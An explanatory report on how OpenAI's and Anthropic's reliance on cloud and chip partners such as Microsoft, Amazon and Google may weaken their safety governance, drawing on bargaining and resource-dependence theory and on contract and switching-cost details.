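# Dependence on Big-Tech Partners and the Safety Governance of Frontier AI Labs

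## What are safety-motivated labs meant to protect, and what do they need from big-tech partners?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe and beneficial, and each gave a governing body the legal power to put that aim ahead of profit. Each also depends on partners, which are far larger technology companies, for the means to build and sell its models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has taken money from Microsoft since 2019. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021, and it draws on Amazon, Google and, since late 2025, Microsoft. Most of these partners sell AI models in competition with the labs they supply.

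Critics of these arrangements argue that a lab cannot act against the wishes of companies it depends on, whatever powers its charter gives its board. Others think large partners make labs steadier and safer. Judging between these views requires knowing what the safeguards are and what the partners provide.

### Why the labs wanted a body that could overrule the business

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as largely autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the founders chose the charitable form to attract private resources "bound by strong commitments to the public good". The letter is advocacy, since OpenAI wrote it to defend a plan to change its structure, but OpenAI had similarly written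 in its 2018 charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The directors of an ordinary company owe their fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, to the company and its shareholders.

OpenAI also wrote in its charter that it feared late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help. An ordinary board could not easily keep that promise, because keeping it would mean giving up the company's most valuable product when it was worth most. Someone had to be able to make that decision over investors' objections.

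In the same charter, OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough without a place at the cutting edge. A lab must therefore be at the frontier to influence how AI develops, but frontier work is very expensive, and most of those who can pay for it want a return. A comparison on index.vn found that OpenAI's 2026 principles soften the charter's language, replacing many "we will" and "we commit" statements with suggestions for the whole industry.

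Anthropic's founders saw a similar need to be at the frontier. They wrote a public purpose into the company's certificate of incorporation, which commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and for the long-term benefit of humanity.

### The safeguards

Safety governance means the boards, trusts, charters and policies that aim to let a lab put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI uses nonprofit control. A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation's control therefore rests on special voting rights and would continue even if its shareholding fell further.

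The safeguard is supposed to work through the threat of dismissal, since directors who neglected the mission could lose their seats. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of the reorganisation, describes the original design as a way to "harness market forces without allowing those forces to overwhelm its charitable purpose". One weakness is that seven of the Foundation's eight directors also took seats on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. OpenAI undertook to move a second director to the same position within a year. The 2025 settlement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) regards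 this as the settlement's most important term.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law balance their shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people their conduct affects. This status gives directors legal protection when they turn down profit, but it does little to make them do so, because under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests.

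Anthropic added a benefit trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that this Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares with no claim on profits. The partners' Class N shares are close to the reverse, with a full claim on profits and no general vote. The idea is that most directors will owe their positions to people who gain nothing from a hurried release.

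The remaining safeguard is the safety policy, a lab's published rules on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards must be in place before further training or release. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Such a policy works by having the lab decide early, before it has a finished model and customers waiting for it, which test results would hold a model back. But the lab can rewrite its own rules, so the policy's strength depends on the managers and directors who apply it.

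### What the partners supply

The most pressing need is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that labs use to train and run models. Most of it belongs to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent it out on terms ranging from an hour to a decade. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development alone, against revenue of $16.28 billion. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a draft prospectus obtained by Reuters, reports that in 2025 the company made an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of almost $4.6 billion.

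The best current figure for the scale of the dependence comes from the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, added up minimum payments of $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on contracts that run as late as 2036. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments are about 31% of its $895.4 billion in total compute and infrastructure commitments, so the three companies are far from its only suppliers.

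The partners' second contribution is distribution. Large businesses already buy computing through the hyperscalers' online marketplaces, so a lab that lists its models there can reach those buyers without its own sales force. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters estimated the fee for 2025 at about 16 cents on the dollar. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a cost, so the marketplaces account for a little less than 48% of the money it keeps after fees. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic presented the arrangement as an advantage, arguing that no single organisation could easily match the reach of the three clouds.

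Labs also need capital. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in an offering of $93.5 billion, seven companies that make or rent out AI hardware bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N stock in a separate private sale (Anthropic, 2026). They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Amazon was not among them, but it had already invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to the Chinese-language newspaper report *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (星島日報, 2026). The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company had raised about $141 billion by October. Partners thus provided a large minority of its funding, and now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it can raise money elsewhere more easily than it can find chips elsewhere.

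Part of the money a partner invests in a lab returns to the partner, because the lab spends heavily on its cloud. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the partners could obtain confidential chip designs, methods of developing models, and figures on customers and revenue. Some partners also held consultation or exclusivity rights. One partner described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future demand for AI infrastructure.

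OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier with hyperscalers' money, which each took well before its own sales could pay for the computing. They turned to hyperscalers because a lab has to pay for a frontier model before it can sell one, and the hyperscalers already owned the data centres. Google's AI lab belongs to a hyperscaler. The main exception is Elon Musk's xAI, which raised its money mostly from other investors and built its own data centre in Memphis. One company that answered the FTC's questions, itself an interested party, believed that only a few developers could push past the best existing models and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to stay ahead.

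### The claim and the counter-claim

Formal authority is the legal right to decide something, while real authority is the practical ability to enforce the decision. This report tests for hollowing out, in which a safeguard keeps its formal authority but loses its real authority because the lab cannot risk displeasing its partner.

The wording distinguishes this concern from several similar ones. A contract that gave a partner a veto over releases would take away formal authority, and anyone with access to the contract could see that. A board that backs down because its staff threaten to resign loses real authority, but the partner is not the cause. A board that agrees with its partner on the merits loses no authority.

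If Anthropic's directors wanted to hold back a finished model for six months, none of the company's partners could vote against them. But a cloud partner could promote its own models to customers instead, or demand tougher terms for the next block of chips, and directors who foresaw this might never propose the delay. The minutes would show no conflict. This kind of influence is hard to test for, because the stronger it is, the less evidence it would leave.

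In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute. It added that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate capacity and which products they promote. These warnings support the view that a partner could hurt the lab, but they deserve only modest weight because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus. They also don't show whether fear of such harm has ever changed a safety decision.

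The counter-claim is that partners strengthen labs in ways that safety needs. On this view, a lab with long contracts and a rich backer is less likely to run out of money and rush out a product to survive. Hyperscalers have spent decades defending data centres, so they can protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) better than a young company could. A partner with billions at stake also has the information and the motive to object when founders behave recklessly.

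That last argument is in tension with the claim about hollowing out, because both rely on the partner's leverage over the lab. A partner that can restrain a founder can also restrain a safety board, and it will choose which to restrain according to its own interests. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft promptly offered him a job.

### Other explanations for a weak safety body

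Safety bodies could be weak for reasons unrelated to partners, so evidence of weakness provides little support for the claim that partners hollowed them out unless it distinguishes partner influence from other causes.

Competition between labs is the most obvious of these pressures, and it is the one OpenAI worried about in 2018. A lab that owned all its data centres would still lose customers by releasing a model six months late. Mowshowitz, reading Anthropic's prospectus, concluded that the company would slow its frontier work only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also noted the company's warning that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic would face this pressure even without Amazon and Google.

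Many staff have a financial reason to resist a delay because they hold shares whose value depends on the next model. They can also leave for a competitor if they dislike a decision. Current and former employees and outside investors together held 47% of OpenAI Group after the 2025 reorganisation.

Ordinary investors can set conditions too. Nolan's *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (2025) reported that funds promised to OpenAI by SoftBank, Thrive and other investors depended on that same reorganisation. Pressure to change the nonprofit's position therefore came from these investors as well as Microsoft. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value the stock less highly because of the company's public benefit duty. If they do, the lower share price will put pressure on Anthropic's directors.

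Founder power is a serious rival explanation, particularly at Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei and their five co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. If the trustees lost an argument, they might have lost it to the founders, with no partner involved.

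Governments can weaken a lab's safety commitments or strengthen them. A government that wanted faster progress, or a military customer that wanted fewer restrictions, might put more pressure on a lab than any supplier. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation in court, used that leverage to win concessions. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the concessions ensured safety would have priority. One of OpenAI's stronger protections, the rule that its directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, exists because state officials asked for it in those negotiations.

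## How can a supplier gain power over a lab's board without holding votes?

None of the big-tech partners can outvote the bodies that choose the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a partner can influence a board by making a decision worse for the lab, whether by charging more for chips, giving scarce capacity to someone else or ending the partnership. Sociologists and economists have studied this kind of influence since the 1960s, usually among car makers, printers and universities, and their work helps explain when a supplier's threats give it real leverage.

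### Dependence and power

In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson defined one party's power over another as equal to the other's dependence on it. A party is more dependent when it badly wants something the other controls, and less dependent when it can get the same thing elsewhere. In the university lecture *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Jaquette gives the example of a professor who needs research money. A foundation has great power over the professor if the research cannot go ahead without its grant and nobody else will fund it, and much less if several other funders would.

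Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, turned this definition into a theory of organisations, known as resource dependence theory. They argue that a supplier can influence an organisation when its resource is important, when the supplier is free to decide who gets it, and when few alternatives exist. Importance depends partly on quantity and partly on whether the organisation could keep going without the resource. Something that makes up a tiny share of costs can still be critical (Nienhüser, 2008, *Resource Dependence Theory*). Every business needs electricity, but a power company gains little say over what its customers do because it is not free to simply refuse to sell it.

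A lab needs compute to train models and serve customers, and cloud companies have much more freedom than power companies to choose who gets scarce capacity. A long contract reduces that freedom while it lasts. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that an organisation is vulnerable when its supply might change, and that relying on a stable and ample supply is not a problem.

Outside power also works through people inside the organisation. Nienhüser quotes Pfeffer and Salancik as saying that this happens mainly through the choice of top executives, which those who control resources will try to influence. Departments that solve the organisation's most pressing problems also gain influence. Jaquette gives the example of a public university that comes to rely on tuition fees, where the head of enrolment gains a larger say in decisions. In a lab short of compute, the same process would favour the executives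 who negotiate with Amazon or Microsoft over the safety staff, who don't bring in compute, even if no partner ever asked for anything.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Nienhüser considers it well confirmed, but concedes that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when an organisation will comply with a demand and when it will resist. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, note that much of the original evidence on mergers and shared directors came from whole industries and may not apply to individual companies. For example, the 1978 data appeared to show competitors sharing directors, which US law had banned since 1914. This was probably because the industry categories were so broad that they grouped drug makers with paint makers.

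### Why a contract does not settle the matter

Economists began studying supplier power by asking why companies buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. One answer is hold-up, in which one party extracts better terms from another that has already made investments useful only within their relationship.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. A publisher rents an installed press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's daily costs of $1,500 to run it and $4,000 to pay for it. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down almost to $3,500, because that is all the next-best customer would pay. The publisher can therefore keep up to $2,000 a day that it had agreed to pay. Even if many publishers competed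 for the press before it was installed, that competition no longer protects the owner.

The press owner can also pressure the publisher. A newspaper that must print tonight has no time to find another press, so the owner can invent breakdowns and ask for more money. Even an illegal threat to remove the press is credible, because a short interruption would cost the newspaper so much. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not, since a book can wait and almost any press can print it. A lab has both kinds of work. It can postpone a training run at some cost, but its customers expect answers at all hours.

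Labs and their partners both make investments tailored to each other. A lab adapts its software to a partner's chips, and a partner builds data centres with one lab in mind. Anthropic's minimum payments to its three cloud partners protect those partners from being left with idle buildings, but don't fix the price of whatever capacity Anthropic needs after the contracts end.

*Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) gives several reasons why long-term contracts have gaps. The parties cannot foresee every event, they often cannot tell what the right response would be until the event happens, and afterwards they may disagree about what happened, sometimes dishonestly. Companies can respond by avoiding the deal, merging, or adding a way to settle disputes, such as arbitration.

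*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that when a contract has a gap, the owner of the asset in question decides what happens. The owner holds the "residual rights of control", meaning every right over the asset that a contract has not given away. If a publisher's contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one. The two sides will probably still agree on the extra run, because both can gain from it, but the owner will take a larger share of the gain. Similarly, if a lab finds a worrying behaviour in a new model and wants thousands of extra chips for six months of testing, and its contract does not cover this, the cloud company decides whether to supply them and at what price.

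Ownership also affects what people choose to work on. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats the right to exclude others from using an asset as the essential right of ownership. In one example, a chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine that is useful only on one yacht, where its only customer, a tycoon, would value the service at 240. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef must later split the 240 three ways with the skipper and the tycoon. The chef's share would be 80, less than the cost of learning the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, gets 120, and learns the cuisine. Nobody gives the chef an order in either case. A lab that expects to bargain with Amazon next year has a similar reason to spend this year on work that Amazon will value.

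Hart and Moore's argument also implies a limit on a partner's power. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, but a company that buys from or supplies another can only cut off the whole company. A cloud partner cannot dismiss a single cautious director, and cutting off the entire lab is a clumsy way to remove one. The partner has more power if it can hire the people it wants from the lab and leave the board behind.

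### Who can afford to walk away

A simple bargaining model shows when a partner's threat should matter. Suppose a partnership produces 100 a year. If it ended, the lab would have 20 and the partner 30, which are their outside options. Staying together therefore creates a surplus of 50. If they split the surplus equally, each gets its outside option plus 25, so the lab gets 45 and the partner 55. The table also shows what happens when either outside option improves.

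| Situation | Lab's outside option | Partner's outside option | Surplus | Lab gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Lab finds other suppliers | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Partner can do without the lab | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the lab's board delays a release for safety reasons, at a cost of 10 to the partner. In the starting position, the partner's income falls from 55 to 45. The partner might threaten to leave, but leaving would reduce its income further, to 30. The threat is therefore not credible, and a board that understands this can ignore it.

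If the lab has other suppliers, the partner's threat to leave becomes credible but gives the lab little reason to worry. The delay reduces the partner's payoff from 35 to 25, and it can get 30 elsewhere, so it would gain by leaving. But the lab's payoff would fall only from 65 to 60. A threat gives a partner power when the partner would gain by carrying it out and the lab would suffer badly.

Both are true if the partner's outside option rises to 80. This could happen if the partner already holds a licence to the lab's technology and can hire its staff, roughly Microsoft's position when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. With the delay, the partner gets 45 but could get 80 by leaving. To keep the partner, the lab would have to hand over 35 of its 45, leaving it with 10, less than the 20 it could make alone. The partnership survives only if the board drops the delay, and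 even then the partner can demand 80. If the board keeps the delay, the lab's income falls from 45 to 20, and the partner may use its licence to release a similar model anyway.

Who bears the cost of a delay also depends on when the two sides bargain. While the contract's terms are fixed, the partner bears the whole cost. If they renegotiate during the delay, they divide 90 instead of 100, and an equal split gives the lab 40 and the partner 50. The lab then bears half the cost of its own caution. A partner's influence should therefore appear mainly when the parties renegotiate, or when the partner no longer needs the lab's board to get what it wants.

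The figures are invented. Real companies don't know each other's outside options so exactly, and they don't always split a surplus equally. In some bargaining models, an outside option only sets a minimum for a party's share, so the parties in the starting position would get 50 each. The partner's threat there would still be empty, and the partner with an outside option of 80 would still get 80. Hart and Moore also report that their main ideas hold under several other ways of dividing the gains.

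### Formal and real authority

The argument so far assumes that the board knows the exact consequences of each choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a superior who has the formal authority to overrule a subordinate but doesn't know enough to judge the alternatives. If their aims don't differ too much, the superior will usually approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse, so the subordinate has the real authority. Aghion and Tirole's examples include a board of directors and its managers.

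Suppose that a board independently finds out which project is best in 20% of cases, and the executives find out in 90%. The board gets its own first choice in 20% of cases. In 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the executives know which project they want, and the board approves it. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead. Overload and urgent deadlines make the board less likely to find out for itself. Trust has the same effect, because a board that broadly shares its executives' aims has less reason to investigate.

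Aghion and Tirole wrote about information inside an organisation, but one could extend their model to what a lab's board learns about its partner. Trustees and independent directors rarely negotiate with Amazon or Microsoft themselves, so they hear about a partner's likely reaction from the executives who do. If a chief executive tells the board that delaying a release would lose the lab its next block of chips, the directors may be unable to check this. An executive who wanted the release could exaggerate the danger and lead the board to give way to a threat the partner never made.

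Aghion and Tirole also discuss a superior who lets subordinates proceed and can stop them later, but loses something by doing so. Such a superior steps in only when the harm is larger than the loss. A partner that might retaliate increases that loss. In the example, a board facing the partner with an outside option of 80 would lose 25 by insisting on a delay, so it would insist only if it valued the extra safety at more than 25. It would probably still stop a release it thought catastrophic, but might let through one it thought merely careless. On this account, a safety body loses its power to make small interventions first.

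In the basic version of the same model, the uninformed superior approves everything because a poor project is still no worse than doing nothing. But Aghion and Tirole show that if one of the possible projects would do serious harm, an uninformed superior can refuse everything until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful one. A safety policy that forbids release until an AI model has passed certain tests gives a board this kind of power, if the board can verify the results.

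### How supplier power would differ from other pressures

The theory of supplier power is useful only where its predictions differ from those of rival explanations, such as competition between labs or founder control.

Timing can help distinguish a partner's pressure from competitive pressure. Competition is always present but should press hardest when a rival releases a better model. A partner's pressure should peak when a contract is up for renewal, when the lab urgently needs more capacity, or when it needs the partner's consent, for example to change its corporate structure. Ordinary investors also set conditions at such moments, so distinguishing them from partners requires looking at the terms. An investor mostly wants a better return or firmer rights over its shares, while a partner also wants things that only a supplier or competitor can use, such as exclusive sales rights, a technology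 licence or a promise to buy its cloud services.

Pressure from a partner and pressure from competitors should also lead to disputes over different safeguards. A partner has a reason to object to a delay in releasing a model that it sells, but little reason to object to stricter rules on staff access to model weights. Some partners also sell rival models of their own and might even welcome a delay. Competitive pressure would work against any safeguard that cost the lab time or money.

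If a lab's partners were limiting its freedom, signing a second or third cloud company should restore some of it. Adding suppliers should change little if the cause was competition, and nothing if the founders were overruling the safety body. These predictions are easier to check than private conversations between a chief executive and a partner, but no lab has changed suppliers while keeping everything else the same.

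### Reasons to doubt that partners can use their power

Dependence is usually mutual. Davis and Cobb recall the favourite case of the hold-up literature, in which General Motors relied on Fisher Body for car bodies and Fisher relied on General Motors to buy them. Partners also own large stakes in the labs, so a partner that damaged a lab would damage its own investment. This is a good reason to expect that partners will not wreck a lab over one delayed model. It offers less protection against steady pressure, because a partner's shares also become more valuable when the lab releases products sooner. The partner therefore has an interest in the lab's profits, while the safety body exists for the occasions when profit and safety conflict.

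Reputation may restrain partners too. Klein and colleagues thought that companies rely heavily on unwritten understandings, which hold because anyone who breaks them loses future business. A cloud company that cut off a lab for being careful would alarm its other customers, some of whom run hospitals and banks on its servers. But customers expect a supplier to bargain hard when a contract ends, and would not punish it for that. They also can't punish what they don't notice, and few outsiders would notice a cloud company recommending its own model a little more often than the lab's.

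Several partners may restrain one another, but only if they can replace one another. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate with several superiors gains freedom, because each superior gets only part of the benefit of stepping in and so makes less effort. Emerson's definition also implies that every extra supplier reduces dependence on the others. But Hart and Moore imagine a yacht whose galley belongs to the chef and whose hull belongs to the skipper. Neither part is useful alone, so the tycoon must reach agreement with both owners. He gets only a third of the value of his own effort, instead of the half he would get if one person owned everything. Amazon's and Google's data centres are at least partly substitutes. A chip maker and a cloud company that houses its chips are more like the galley and the hull, and either can hold up a lab that needs both. Having rival partners also does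 little to protect a lab if they all want the same early release.

*Control and autonomy*, a study of non-profit organisations and their funders, compared four kinds of funding, from contracts to gifts, and concluded that outside control and independence can go together. Some organisations used a funder's demands to develop their own strategies for becoming independent. This may be partly relevant to OpenAI, which began as a charity, but funders of non-profits do not usually sell competing products.

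### Studies of labs and cloud companies

Research on AI has produced more evidence of the conditions for supplier power than of its use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and that most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries of these companies or had formed "compute partnerships" with them. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Hugging Face and Stability AI among the developers tied to a large cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats this position as an opportunity for compute providers to act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. If that worked, a government could use the cloud companies' leverage over labs to enforce safety rules, which could support a lab's safety board even though the same leverage also threatens it.

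The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) remains the closest look at the contracts. Besides the terms described earlier, it found that the agreements left open a later full acquisition. The FTC staff also noted that partners might use what they learned from a lab to develop competing models. In the bargaining example's terms, each transfer of knowledge would slightly improve the partner's outside option, even if the contract and the lab's voting structure stayed the same. The staff relied on documents that five companies submitted up to September 2024. They warned that the study was not a formal economic analysis, and they anonymised many details, which makes it hard to tell which partner held which right.

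*Mapping the AI Supply Chain (2026)* sorts the ties between companies into types that include investment, provision, ownership and one-sided dependency. It classifies a tie as provision rather than one-sided dependency whenever the source describes a deliberate supply. A cloud contract would therefore count as provision whether the lab could replace it in a week or could not survive losing it.

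## How hard is it for a lab to change its compute partner?

A partner's threat to stop supplying a lab is only as serious as the lab's switching cost, which is the money, time and output it would lose by moving to another partner. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added suppliers quickly in the past two years, but neither has dropped a major one. A lab that can add suppliers has more bargaining power over its next contract but may still be unable to leave its existing ones.

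### Exclusive contracts

OpenAI started with the strictest kind of arrangement. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft invested more in January 2023 and announced that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. When OpenAI needed Oracle's data centres in 2024, Microsoft joined the deal, and OpenAI used the data centres as an extension of Azure.

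In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusivity on new capacity would become a right of first refusal. A company bound by such a right must usually let the holder match another supplier's terms before signing with that supplier. If Oracle offered OpenAI a block of chips for $10 billion, for example, Microsoft could take the contract at that price. OpenAI would at least pay a market price, but rivals have less reason to prepare a careful bid if Microsoft can match it. Microsoft also said it had "approved" OpenAI's building additional capacity, mainly for research and training, so OpenAI still needed its main supplier's consent to build elsewhere.

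The right of first refusal did not limit OpenAI to one supplier. While it was in force, OpenAI signed with Oracle and agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD chips. OpenAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, lists both deals among its recent work.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute, which left OpenAI free to train its models on other providers' chips. In the same agreement, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Azure also remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's API until the declaration of AGI, except for US national security customers, so other companies could build on OpenAI's models only through Azure.

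This restriction became a problem when OpenAI made a $50 billion deal with Amazon. According to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*, new terms in April 2026 removed the legal risk. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products must appear there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI also keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The announced terms do not reduce that payment if OpenAI moves its computing elsewhere.

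OpenAI took seven years to get out of exclusivity with Microsoft, which gained something at each recent step. In January 2025 OpenAI made a large new Azure commitment, in October it made another, worth $250 billion, and in April 2026 Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's compute supply was still concentrated in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue that year went to Microsoft, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion.

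### Moving a training run to different chips

A lab that is legally free to change suppliers still has to make its software run on the new supplier's hardware. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, its system for running general calculations on graphics chips (GPUs), and programmers have since written a great many fast routines for it. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, rival chips designed for AI, each have their own compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip.

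Most researchers write models in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX rather than directly in CUDA. The framework handles most of the chip-specific work, so a small model may need few changes to run on a new chip. Moving a frontier model's training, which runs across tens of thousands of chips, is much harder.

Engineers start by replacing the routines their team wrote by hand for the old chip, which are usually the ones that mattered most for speed. They must then work out a new way to divide the model among chips, because no single chip can hold it and the chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia's systems link GPUs through central switches, while Google wires each TPU to its neighbours in a grid, so a division that keeps GPUs busy may leave TPUs waiting for data.

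The team then trains small versions of the model on both kinds of chip and compares them, because chips round numbers differently and a small error can spoil a run weeks later. It scales up only after this comparison, and learns how the new machines fail as it does. Labs have good reason to do all this between training runs. A lab could convert a half-trained model's weights and continue on new chips, but if the model then got worse, its engineers would struggle to tell whether the move was the cause.

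Faults can appear long after a lab has learned to use a chip. In August 2025, after Anthropic had used TPUs for years, a bug in Google's compiler made some Claude models occasionally skip the most likely next word. Anthropic needed more than a week to trace the problem and undo the change that had exposed it.

Labs rarely disclose what it costs to change compute partners. The closest to a published figure is a statement in Anthropic's prospectus about its software for spreading work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says this software took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That probably overstates the cost of a single move, since the software covers four chip families and also decides which job runs where. Anthropic also has a reason to stress how hard its technology is to copy,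 because it is selling shares.

Computing capacity left idle during a move may cost a lab more than the engineers who carry it out. Research computing cost Anthropic $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.6 billion a month. If a move left half of that capacity idle for one month, Anthropic would waste about $800 million, not counting the delay to its next model. Coding agents should make porting cheaper, because much of the work is programming that can be tested by checking that the model behaves the same on both chips.

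### Data, tools and customers

Moving the data is fairly cheap. At Amazon's list price of 5 cents a gigabyte for large volumes, copying 100 petabytes out of its cloud would cost about $5 million. The transfer would take about three months over a single connection of 100 gigabits a second, and less over several. Rebuilding the tools around the data takes more effort. A lab's storage, staff permissions, monitoring and job scheduling all rely on one cloud's services, and its security team has to check the replacements before trusting them with model weights.

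A lab that moves could also lose some of the customers it reaches through a cloud company's marketplace. Anthropic could train its models elsewhere and still sell them through Amazon, but Amazon would then have less reason to promote them. Many large companies have promised to spend a certain amount with one cloud company and can count marketplace purchases towards that amount, so some would stay with their cloud and choose another model.

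### Capacity that labs book years ahead

Even a lab with perfectly portable software needs another source of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, and that Anthropic's shortage was causing usage limits and outages. The shortage continued into the autumn. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini, according to the analyst Patience. Anthropic therefore has little spare capacity to absorb the loss of a partner, and as Kahn notes, many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

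Anthropic secured its computing capacity by committing to minimum payments, which the 2 November version of its prospectus puts at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the version from a week earlier. The table shows how Anthropic could leave each of its main computing contracts, using terms from Sean, from Patience and from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

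| Supplier | Amount and period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for any capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
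| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | The deal depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may end the deal because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

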